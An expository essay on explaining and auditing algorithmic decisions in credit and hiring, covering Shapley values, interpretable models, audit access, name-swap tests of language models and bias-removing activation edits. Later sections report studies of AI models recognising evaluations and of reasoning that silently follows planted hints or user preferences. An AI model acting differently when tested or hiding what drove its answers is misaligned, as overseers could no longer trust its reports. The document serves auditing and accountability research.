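American lenders generally have to tell people the main reasons for refusing them credit. This is easy with a points scorecard, because each item adds the same number of points whatever the rest of the file contains. Suppose a lender gives up to 40 points for length of credit history, 30 for number of accounts and 30 for repayment record, and approves anyone with at least 70. An applicant gets 10, 25 and 30, for a total of 65. She lost 30 points on history and only 5 on accounts, so the main reason for the refusal is her short history. She can also see that 5 more points for history or accounts would have been enough.

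A learned model may not work like that, because the effect of one fact can depend on another. For example, suppose a lender refuses credit only when an applicant has both a short credit history and a "thin file" (very few accounts). Someone with just one of these problems gets the loan. An applicant with both asks which one caused the refusal.

A popular way to answer uses Shapley values, an idea from game theory for dividing a result fairly among the people who produced it. Start with an applicant who has neither problem, add the problems one at a time, and note how much each changes the result. Then do this in every possible order and take the average. Let *v* be 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. The short history's share is

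½ [*v*(history) − *v*(neither)] + ½ [*v*(both) − *v*(thin file)] = ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = ½.

The same calculation assigns the other half of the responsibility to the thin file. But in a counterfactual test, removing either the short history or the thin file alone is enough for the lender to approve the loan, so calling each problem half responsible seems to understate its role.

Now suppose a second lender refuses anyone with either problem. For an applicant who has both, the Shapley values are again one half each.

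| Lender's rule | Shapley values | Applicant fixes one problem | Applicant fixes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if both are present | ½ and ½ | Approved | Approved |
| Refuse if either is present | ½ and ½ | Refused | Approved |

The two applicants would receive the same explanation, but one of them would have to do twice as much to get a loan.

The values also depend on the starting point, and software often starts from the average applicant rather than a perfect one. Suppose half of all applicants have a short history, one in ten has a thin file, and the two problems are unrelated. The first lender then refuses 5% of all applicants, 10% of those with a short history and 50% of those with a thin file. In percentage points, the value for the short history is now ½ (10 − 5) + ½ (100 − 50) = 27.5, and the value for the thin file is ½ (50 − 5) + ½ (100 − 10) = 67.5. The lender's letter would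 give the thin file as the main reason, although the rule treats the two problems identically. If thin files became more common, the values would change even if the lender kept the same rule.

These calculations are all correct, but they answer different questions, and the lender usually decides which one to answer. Counterfactual explanations involve a similar choice. Rudin's example is a letter saying that the applicant would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. She objects that the smallest change that would help may differ from person to person. An applicant with few accounts and a short credit history might find it easy to open another account or might prefer to wait, and the lender doesn't know which. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that after-the-fact explanations can also be made to look harmless when the decision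 was not.

The lender's best explanation would be the rule itself, "we refuse people who have both problems." The lender can say that because the rule uses only two facts. When a rule uses hundreds of interacting facts, there may be no such sentence.

### The case for models that people can read

Rudin thinks that explaining unreadable models is a mistake whenever a decision seriously affects someone's life. If an explanation matched a model perfectly, it could replace the model, so any explanation of a model we still need has to be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong about one decision in ten, and an applicant can't tell whether hers is one of them.

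An explanation can also predict a model's answers well and still give the wrong reason for them. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on things like age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. ProPublica's formula could then have reproduced the scores using race even though COMPAS doesn't use it. The difference matters legally because it separates disparate treatment from disparate impact.

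The usual defence of unreadable models is that they predict better. Rudin says this is often false when the data consist of meaningful facts in a table. Her main example is CORELS, an algorithm that looks for short lists of rules. It minimises

(share of past cases the rules get wrong) + *λ* × (number of rules),

where *λ* is the price of an extra rule. If *λ* is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced three rules. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Everyone else gets a prediction of no arrest. This model was about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 facts about each person. If people mistype 1% of those facts, more than half of the completed forms will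 contain an error.

So a learned model can be readable, and Rudin wants governments to ban unreadable models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable one exists. She also suggests a weaker rule requiring companies to report how well readable models perform at the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) proposes a stricter version of the ban, under which a company would have to prove that no readable model has similar accuracy. That would be very hard to prove, and the paper predicts that companies would rarely, if ever, get to use unreadable models for such decisions.

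The weaker rule seems worth having. A company would have to do some work, and an overseer would learn how much accuracy the unreadable model adds. The case for a ban depends on how far Rudin's examples generalise. Criminal records and credit files suit her approach, but a résumé is free text, and somebody has to extract meaningful facts from it first. She acknowledges that readable models can take more effort and expertise to build, and that many organisations lack people who can build them.

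A rule that everyone can read can still be unacceptable, as Duke Power's diploma requirement was. The advantage of a readable rule is that people know what they are arguing about. A judge who sees that the CORELS model counts being a young man against a defendant can ask whether it should.

### A regulator who sees only a summary

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, are more willing to accept unreadable models. They describe a game between a lender, who wants to predict repayment as accurately as possible, and a regulator, who also wants a smaller gap between the average scores of minority applicants and everyone else. The regulator can't take in the lender's whole model, so it sees only a summary, the simple weighted formula that best reproduces the model's scores from a few facts about each applicant. The regulator sets the summary's weights, and the lender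 can then use any model whose summary has those weights.

The lender's best response is to obey the regulator on the summary and otherwise do what it would have done anyway:

score = (regulator's weights × chosen facts) + (whatever the lender's own model adds beyond its summary).

Blattner and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hiring manager whose algorithm considers college degrees and résumé gaps. If the summary covers only degrees, the company controls how much a degree counts, but the manager can still penalise gaps as heavily as they like. Women may then lose out if they have more gaps than men.

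A summary about gaps would have solved this problem, even if degrees explain more of the variation in scores. Many explanation tools report the facts that best describe a model's overall behaviour. Blattner and colleagues show that the regulator does better with a *targeted* explanation, which uses the facts that best capture what it and the lender disagree about. A regulator worried about racial disparities should therefore look at the proxies for race, meaning the facts that best predict it.

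They also work out when the regulator should prefer a simple model that it can understand completely. Let *L* be the score the lender would ideally give an applicant, *G* the score the regulator would ideally give, and *s* a short list of facts, which may differ between the two policies. The complex model with a targeted explanation is better for the regulator when

min E[(*L* − *G* − *β*·*s*)²] < min E[(*G* − *β*·*s*)²],

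where E is the average over applicants and each side uses the weights *β* that make it smallest. The left side is the error in summarising the disagreement, and the right side is the error in summarising the regulator's whole ideal score. If the two parties disagree about one thing that is easy to describe, the regulator should allow the complex model and control that one thing. If they disagree in many complicated ways, or if a good score is simple anyway, it should insist on the simple model.

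To test this, the researchers used about 300,000 credit files of Americans who had opened a credit card in 2012. They trained complex models on 518 variables to predict repayment over two years, and compared them with simple formulas using five. They assumed the lender would approve anyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying. The gaps below are in percentage points, and a lower prediction error is better.

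| Model | Gap in approvals | Gap in average scores | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no restriction | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, general explanation | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted explanation | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, chosen by lender | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, chosen by regulator | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |

With the targeted explanation, the approval gap almost disappeared, and the model still predicted better than either simple formula. The regulator's own simple formula had a slightly smaller gap in average scores, but it was the least accurate model. A second test, with a regulator who worried about defaults in a recession, also favoured complex models with targeted explanations.

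This is good evidence against forcing lenders to use a crude formula, but weaker evidence against Rudin, who would presumably want a readable model that somebody had spent time improving, not a five-variable regression. The two proposals also serve different people. A regulator can use a targeted explanation to shrink a gap across thousands of applicants, but that explanation won't reliably tell one applicant why the lender refused her. The regulator also needs data on race to construct the explanation, and the researchers had to estimate race from names and addresses.

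### How much an auditor has to see

A summary is useful to a regulator only if it describes the model the lender really uses. Casper and colleagues distinguish several kinds of access an auditor might have when checking this. With black-box access, the auditor submits cases and sees the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer. White-box access lets the auditor see everything inside the model and retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as its training data, source code, documentation and internal test results.

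They argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor who sees only a model's answers can find failures but can't show that no others exist. The results depend on which cases the auditor tries, and a developer who knows those cases in advance can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing anything else. Finding a failure this way also reveals little about its cause. In the health-score case, the cause was the choice to predict spending, which an auditor could have learned from a page of documentation but might not have learned from millions of numbers inside the model.

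Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defend black-box access as the minimum every auditor should get. They argue mainly that the same training data can produce many different models, so only tests of the finished model show how it will behave. Such tests also reveal few trade secrets, and the same audit can work on very different systems. They accept that tests can't show what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice. But they claim that the results of a black-box test are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's real behaviour, whereas managers in an audit could lie about whom they would hire.

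That guarantee assumes an honest developer. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) later tested what happens without one in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, training well over a thousand small models for each of two simulated audits. In one, the auditor had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Querying the model more reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditor had enough computing power to analyse the predictions. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap is calculated from the predictions.

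In the other simulation, the developer sometimes cheated. When the auditor asked about one case, the developer returned the model's answer to a similar case with the opposite result. An auditor who saw only the final answers detected this no better than by guessing, with an AUC of about 0.50 regardless of the number of questions. Access to the model's raw scores and internal layers raised the AUC by about 0.19 on average. These were tiny models with five inputs and artificial data, so the exact figures may not carry over to a commercial hiring system. The basic problem would, because a plausible false answer contains no sign that it came from a different case.

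Black-box access therefore seems enough to measure a gap when the developer is honest, but not when the developer controls the answers and has a reason to cheat. Covert testing partly gets around this problem. The woman who applied twice to iTutorGroup didn't need to see inside its software, because the company couldn't know that her second application was a test.

Auditors often have less access than they would like. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that outside researchers often rely on black-box tests and that companies are becoming more restrictive as competition increases. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes grading audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI by how much confidence each audit justifies. A few weeks of mostly black-box testing would earn a low grade, and a high grade would require years of oversight with white-box access.

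An employer that uses a hiring model may not have full access to it either. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classifies investigators by the records they can obtain, and its typical grey-box investigator is a business that uses another firm's model. If the office administrator's employer bought its screening software, the compliance officer can probably get the log of her application, but the vendor has the training data and the record of what it chose to have the model predict.

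## Testing a language model by changing one fact in a case

An employer that screens applicants with a rented language model can still give the model any file. The compliance officer could use the method of the matched-résumé experiment and resubmit the office administrator's résumé with the same advertisement and instructions but a name more common among white Americans. The officer could then do the same with every other résumé the company received that year.

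Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used this test on 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and only their names differed. Each model read one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, about ten times as many applications as the economists in the original experiment sent to employers.

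### Counting the answers that change

Suppose the officer runs 2,500 résumés through the company's model twice, once under a white-sounding name and once under a Black-sounding one. The counts below are invented.

| | Yes under Black-sounding name | No under Black-sounding name |
|---|---|---|
| Yes under white-sounding name | 1,200 | 224 |
| No under white-sounding name | 131 | 945 |

The name made no difference in 2,145 pairs, so those pairs can't show which group the model's decisions favor. Of the other 355 résumés, the model accepted 224 only under the white-sounding name and 131 only under the Black-sounding one. The difference is 93, or 3.7% of all pairs, which is also the gap between the two acceptance rates.

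If the model preferred neither group, each of the 355 changed answers would be like a coin toss. About 178 would favour each group, with a standard deviation of √355 / 2, or about 9.4. The actual count of 224 is almost five standard deviations too high. McNemar's test, the standard one for paired answers, squares this distance. With *b* and *c* as the two counts of changed answers,

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (224 − 131)² / 355 ≈ 24.

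A model with no preference would score above 3.84 in 5% of tests and reach 24 in roughly one test in a million. The same gap can be much weaker evidence if the model changes its answers more often. With 1,000 changes one way and 907 the other, the difference would still be 93, but the score would be only 4.5.

The formula treats every pair as a separate piece of evidence. Gao and colleagues had four pairs for each advertisement, so they repeated the analysis with the advertisement as the unit and reached the same conclusions.

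The gap understates how often changing the name changes the decision. In the invented example, 14% of the decisions changed, although the gap is under 4 points. Among the real models, Llama-3.1-8B gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%), with a gap of 3 points. Some of those changes may have nothing to do with race, because names also suggest things like income and citizenship, and a model can give different answers to the same request, even on the setting meant to prevent this. The officer can measure this random variation by submitting each file twice unchanged.

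### Why audits disagree about the direction

The oldest model that Gao and colleagues tested, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured white-sounding names, as employers did in the field experiments. It accepted only the candidate with the white-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the candidate with the Black-sounding name in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black-sounding names by 0.4 to 3.0 points and four showed no clear preference. Two of those nine results could be due to chance, because the study tested 14 models. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while ten of the twelve newer models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

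Gao and colleagues suggest that early models copied the patterns in their training text, that developers then overcorrected in the later stages of training, and that the newest models are approaching neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this explanation. Their gap was 2.1 points in favor of white-sounding names in 2023, 0.6 points the other way in 2024, and almost zero in 2026. But one model is weak evidence about a generation, and the experiment didn't examine how developers trained their models.

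A more recent audit found no clear bias. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They planned 36 comparisons between white applicants and other groups. Chance should make about two of these look significant, so they applied a stricter threshold. No comparison passed it. Interview decisions for Black and white applicants differed by 0.2 percentage points, with an average acceptance rate of 56%.

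Finding no bias is informative only if the test could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by planting disparities of known size in the triage rankings. Their method measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably tell disparities of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. A large bias in these conditions is therefore unlikely, but a small one could remain. They also found that being listed first of four candidates improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to that of any demographic group, and one that an employer checking only for race and sex would miss.

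Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the rating format could explain the conflicting results. Lukk had found in 2026 that models deciding on requests for charitable aid favoured minority claimants when rating them one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. If this were generally true, auditors could get opposite answers by choosing a different format. Vohra and Ravikiran found no such reversal in hiring, lending or triage. However, they allowed ties, and a model that must put identical applicants in order might behave differently.

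The type of decision the model has to make seems to matter more. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked seven older models three separate questions about the same 120 résumés. On average, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than an identical man, and they generally rated women as more qualified. Yet five of the seven offered women less money. An auditor would therefore have reported a bias against men or against women depending on whether they asked only about hiring or only about pay.

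Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, also found higher salary estimates for men, by 1% to 2.8%, using 2,484 résumés and five models. But besides names and pronouns, their male and female versions differed in adjectives, with words like "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. The researchers therefore ran a second test on 300 résumés with the same wording for both sexes. A man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models when the prompt told the model to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of the four when it told the model to act as a senior expert. Part of the original gap came from the adjectives, which is why an auditor should change one fact at a time.

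The job advertisement can also affect the result. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, gave six models candidates with identical qualifications and varied the advertisements. Words like "competitive" and "decisive" lowered women's scores, while words like "collaborative" and "supportive" partly reversed this. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" had a larger effect on the scores of candidates who weren't white. In the gender test, the job titles changed along with the wording, and the prompts stated each candidate's race or sex outright, which a résumé seldom does. The models are also small enough to run on a home computer, so larger ones might be less affected.

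The country made surprisingly little difference in the one audit designed to test its effect. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, converted 60 résumés into the standard Japanese format and wrote every instruction in Japanese. Women hold only about 11% of managerial jobs in Japan, so a model that copied local practice should have favoured men. Instead, women scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale across the five models. Telling the models to ignore gender barely reduced this gap, but removing the name eliminated nearly all of it.

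These audits can all be right about the models and tasks they tested, but they give the compliance officer little basis for predicting which way the company's system leans, because a different model, question or advertisement might reverse the result. The officer has to test the system the company uses, and repeat the test when any part of it changes.

### Adding the company's details

Even a test of the right model can make it look less biased than it is. In earlier studies, telling a model not to discriminate was enough to remove almost all bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, repeated this with real résumés from information technology workers, changing only the names. They tried four instructions, ranging from a short reminder about the law to a detailed set of principles for fair hiring. As expected, the models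 showed very little bias.

The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page, as a real employer might. They kept the instructions against discrimination. Mistral Small 24B went from a 2-point gap in interview rates to an 11-point gap in favour of Black candidates. With Meta's details in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

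Phrases on the careers page, such as Meta's "people from all backgrounds", were an obvious possible cause of the bias, but gaps of similar size remained after Karvonen and Marks deleted them all. They didn't find out what caused the bias.

The gap also depended on the form of the answer. It disappeared when the commercial models had to reason in writing before answering, and returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gerszberg and colleagues found that asking for reasons made their models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone. An auditor who adds "explain your decision" to a prompt that normally asks for a yes or no may therefore get explanations for different decisions from the ones the company has been making.

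Comparing the two versions of each résumé revealed a bias that reading the explanations would not have exposed. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations for words about race and gender and had GPT-4o review them, but found none that mentioned either. They also checked Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning on 63 résumés where its decision changed with the candidate's race or sex, and found no reference to them there.

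Removing names would not have fully solved the problem either. In another test, Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni network to anonymous résumés. Some listed Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, and others listed Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. Anonymising the Japanese résumés had worked because the name was almost the only clue to gender, but real applications often contain other clues.

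### Editing the model instead of the prompt

Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing how the models represent race and gender internally. A language model turns the text it processes into long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations separately for texts about Black people and texts about white people, then subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction in which the activations tend to move when a person's race changes.

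Let *u* be that direction, scaled to length one, and *v* the model's activations at some point while it reads a résumé. The product *v*·*u* measures how far the activations lie along the direction. Let *b* be the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. The edit replaces *v* with

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*) *u*.

For example, if texts about Black people average 2 along this direction and texts about white people average 6, then *b* is 4. The edit sets every résumé's value along this direction to 4 and changes nothing else in the activations. Karvonen and Marks applied it at every layer of the model and to every piece of the text, and did the same for gender.

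The remaining gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked on real résumés with company details, even though the researchers had worked out the directions from short invented scenarios. It greatly reduced the bias based on colleges too, which is the best evidence that the models were reacting to race there and not to some difference in the colleges' prestige. The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

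This remedy requires access to the model's internals, so the researchers could apply it only to models that anyone can download. An employer that uses GPT-4o would have to ask OpenAI to apply it. The tests also left out detailed job descriptions and covered only Black and white candidates, and only men and women.

The models in this experiment are now well over a year old, and the ones that looked fair in Vohra and Ravikiran's 2026 tests are newer. But those tests used deliberately minimal prompts, and the older models had also looked fair in simple tests. The 2026 results therefore don't show that newer models would stay fair once an employer added its own text to the prompt. A vendor's certificate has the same weakness if the vendor tested the model with a generic prompt.

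### Refusals that count as fairness

Instead of résumés, some fairness tests use direct questions, such as which of several races a reoffending prisoner probably belongs to. Developers train models to refuse these questions, and many tests score a refusal as a fair answer.

Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silenced Biases*, asked each of ten models about 100,000 questions of this kind while suppressing refusals. They suppressed them with an edit much like Karvonen and Marks's, but found the direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. Compared with an even split, Llama-3.1-8B then named Black people as likely reoffenders 460% more often and chose Americans 810% more often when asked which nationality would make a strong job candidate.

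The edit might have created these preferences instead of revealing them, so Himelstein and colleagues checked that the requests they used to find the refusal direction didn't mention social groups. They also ran an established bias test before and after the edit, and the scores hardly changed. The results are good evidence that a refusal doesn't make a model fair, but weaker evidence about hiring, because a model that picks a race when made to choose from a list may not use that association when it reads one person's résumé.

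Changing the name on a résumé mostly avoids refusals, since the request doesn't ask about race. But when Hoffstedde and colleagues used software to replace names with a placeholder, GPT-4o's safety filter refused 42% of the requests. An auditor who discards refusals could be measuring bias on an unrepresentative set of applicants.

### When the model recognises the test

An employer that knows an application is fake can treat it especially well, and a language model might do something similar if it recognises an audit. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness".

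The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, found in one test that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 96% of cases, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents such results as part of a wider decline in how easily people can catch a model misbehaving. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that some of the relevant properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

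A model can represent its situation as a possible test without changing its behaviour. In its own audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity to try to identify when behaviour was affected. It found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice, compared with 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. This is a good objection because an overseer needs that information to decide how far to discount a reassuring result.

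Neither figure comes from a test of résumé screening. Vohra and Ravikiran provide more direct evidence. They showed models requests the models had received earlier and asked what the requests were for. Some requests contained four copies of one application under names associated with different races. The models identified these as fairness tests every time when given a list of possible purposes, and 89% of the time without a list. When the four applications differed in quality, which disguised the comparison, the models identified the test only 2% of the time without a list and 70% of the time with one. But with a list, they also gave this answer for 74% of similar requests that had no racial difference, so the list probably suggested the answer.

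In the obvious tests, the models rated the four candidates as tied every time. A tie is the correct answer when applications are otherwise identical, and the models also tied all the candidates who differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The ties therefore do not by themselves show that the models were masking a racial preference. Such a preference should have appeared in the disguised tests, where Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear sign of one.

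No study has shown a language model hiding discrimination because it recognised a fairness audit. Lukk's work on charitable aid comes closest, since the disparities grew several times larger when the test was disguised. However, disguising a test also changes the applications the model compares, which might itself affect the disparities. Karvonen and Marks' results are also consistent with hiding, since the models decided fairly in artificial prompts but showed bias in realistic ones. But they didn't measure whether the models recognised the artificial prompts as tests, and the company details could have changed the decisions in some other way. To settle the question, researchers would have to change whether a model believes someone is testing it while keeping the applications the same.

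The compliance officer can make the test hard for the model to recognise by taking real requests from the company's log and changing only the name. Each request would contain one résumé and the company's usual text, so it would look like ordinary work. The officer can also compare the decisions the model has already made about real applicants from different groups. The model had no test to recognise in those cases, but the officer has to work out which applicants were similarly qualified, as researchers did with the police stops.

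## Whether a model's stated reasons report what moved it

The compliance officer could also ask the model why it rejected the office administrator. A language model can write a page comparing her experience with the advertisement and explaining where she falls short, whereas a scoring rule only adds up points and an ordinary learned model only returns a number. If the explanation reliably reported what caused the decision, an overseer could learn from one reading what otherwise takes thousands of paired tests.

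A chain of thought is the reasoning text a language model writes before or alongside its answer. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of the past year's papers that built on a chain of thought also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among medical AI papers, the share was 38%.

There is a decent argument for trusting the written reasoning of newer "reasoning models" more than the explanations ordinary language models give. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in writing before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that this training rewards the final answer and doesn't directly reward the reasoning text, so the text matters only to the extent that it helps the model reach a good answer. An ordinary model's explanation is under the same pressure as the rest of its output to look helpful and harmless. Reasoning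 text should therefore be more like rough working than like a justification written for a reader.

Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it reports what produced the decision, whether or not those reasons are good. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways that reasoning text can fall short of this, and no single test catches all three. A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. It may need the extra processing that comes with writing more words, although the words don't describe that processing. Or its choice of words may carry information that no ordinary reader would notice.

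### Planting a hint

The most common test looks for justifications written after the fact. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes it. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, and the model picks C. The researcher then asks again, adding "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A." If the model switches to A and its reasoning doesn't mention the professor, the researcher counts the reasoning as unfaithful. The researcher leaves out cases where the answer stays the same, because there is no sign that the hint had any effect.

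In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced a method for testing whether models' explanations report what influenced their answers. They gave models prompts that favoured a particular answer, for instance by attributing it to an expert. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations didn't mention the cue (Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*). In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left the hint out was longer, on average, than reasoning that mentioned it. When further training rewarded the use of hints, the models used them more but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

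Young repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, most of them newer. Depending on the model, they mentioned an influential hint 39.7% to 89.9% of the time. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. These rates are rough because they depend on how mentions are identified. Young found that three automatic methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so a difference of a few points between two models means very little.

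For the most advanced models, outsiders depend mainly on what the developers publish. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less faithful in some scenarios than that of an earlier model. Anthropic kept finding unfaithful reasoning in its tests, though less of it in more powerful models. The companies measure faithfulness differently, and none reports a full set of tests, so nobody can use these results to rank them.

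### Hidden reasoning and the final answer

Reasoning models produce two texts, the reasoning and the answer that the user sees. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), compares the two in 10,506 cases where one of the 12 models gave the wrong answer that a hint had suggested.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
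| Reasoning leaves it out | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Models differed widely in how often they mentioned the hint in their reasoning but not in their answer. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its 819 answers, while Qwen3.5-27B mentioned it in the reasoning alone in only 19.6% of cases. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. Models usually cited a professor's opinion in both places, but they mentioned leaked or unauthorised information in the reasoning alone in 62.7% of cases.

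Young searched for keywords, some of which ("source", "pattern") could easily appear in a long piece of reasoning without referring to the hint. A model might also have made some of the same mistakes without the hint. Still, the final answers left out so much that an employer who stores only those is probably discarding the more informative text.

Real influences on a decision seldom look like a note from a professor. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tried something closer to office life. They gave 15 models questions along with evidence of the user's views, such as a political leaning. Sometimes the evidence was a plain summary, and sometimes it was a batch of emails or a browsing history from which the model had to infer the leaning. It arrived either in the user's message or through a tool,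 as if the model had looked it up. The researchers then measured silent tailoring:

share of answers that silently follow the preference = (share that follow it) × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision to follow it).

If half the answers follow the user's preference and the reasoning records that decision in 40% of those, then 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) follow the preference without recording the decision. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the evidence came through a tool, and also when they had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably make them record it more often. A screening system that can search a hiring manager's old emails might therefore adopt the manager's preferences without recording that it had done so.

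The compliance officer could order the model to list everything that influenced it, but would have no way to tell the real influences on the list from the invented ones. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested this approach on 11 models. Without special instructions, the models mentioned a planted hint in 20.7% of trials, counting trials where the hint had no effect on the answer. When told to report hints, they always did, but they also reported hints in 68.2% of control questions that contained none, and they got fewer questions right.

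### Factors that the reasoning leaves out

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for hidden influences in ordinary decisions about jobs, loans and university places. They call a factor an *unverbalized bias* if it meets two conditions. Each application has two versions, one with the factor added or emphasised and one with it removed or played down. *D*⁺ is the number of applications the model accepts only in the first version, and *D*⁻ is the number it accepts only in the second.

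- *D*⁺ and *D*⁻ must differ by more than chance would explain, according to McNemar's test.
- Among the *D*⁺ + *D*⁻ applications whose decision changed, the model's reasoning must cite the factor as a reason no more than 30% of the time.

Suppose adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changes a model's decision on 350 loan applications, 220 from rejection to approval and 130 from approval to rejection. If the model cites religion in its reasoning for 40 of them (11%), religion is an unverbalized bias. If it does so for 120 (34%), the bias is just as large but doesn't count as unverbalized. Repeating the applicant's religion in a summary doesn't count as citing it, but saying that religion is "not a factor" does, because a reader at least learns that the topic came up.

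"Bias" here means only that the factor shifts decisions. The factor might be a good reason that the model didn't mention, and somebody still has to judge whether it is.

Nobody can guess every factor worth testing, so the researchers automated the search. Their software sorts the applications into ten groups by similarity and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications, without seeing any of the decisions, and suggests facts that might sway a decision. It also writes instructions for adding each fact to an application and for removing it. Another model checks whether these edits change anything else, which eliminated 42% of the suggested facts.

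Then the model being tested decides on the original applications. The software drops any factor that the model's reasoning cites more than 30% of the time, since that factor isn't hidden. It runs paired tests on the rest, starting with 20 applications from each group and doubling the number at each stage. Along the way, it drops any factor that the reasoning cites too often when decisions change, or that has almost no chance of reaching significance. It stops testing a factor early if the evidence for it is overwhelming. To limit false alarms, the software divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of factors, so with 50 factors, each has to pass at 0.1%.

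Arcuschin and colleagues ran this search on seven models from five companies, using 1,336 job applications, 2,500 invented loan applications and 1,500 invented university applications. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, usually without citing gender or race. Most of these effects were about 3 to 5 percentage points, and the effects in loans and admissions ranged from 1.5 to 6 points. They also found influences that earlier manual audits had not covered. Two of Google's models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone, and QwQ-32B favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't ask for any language.

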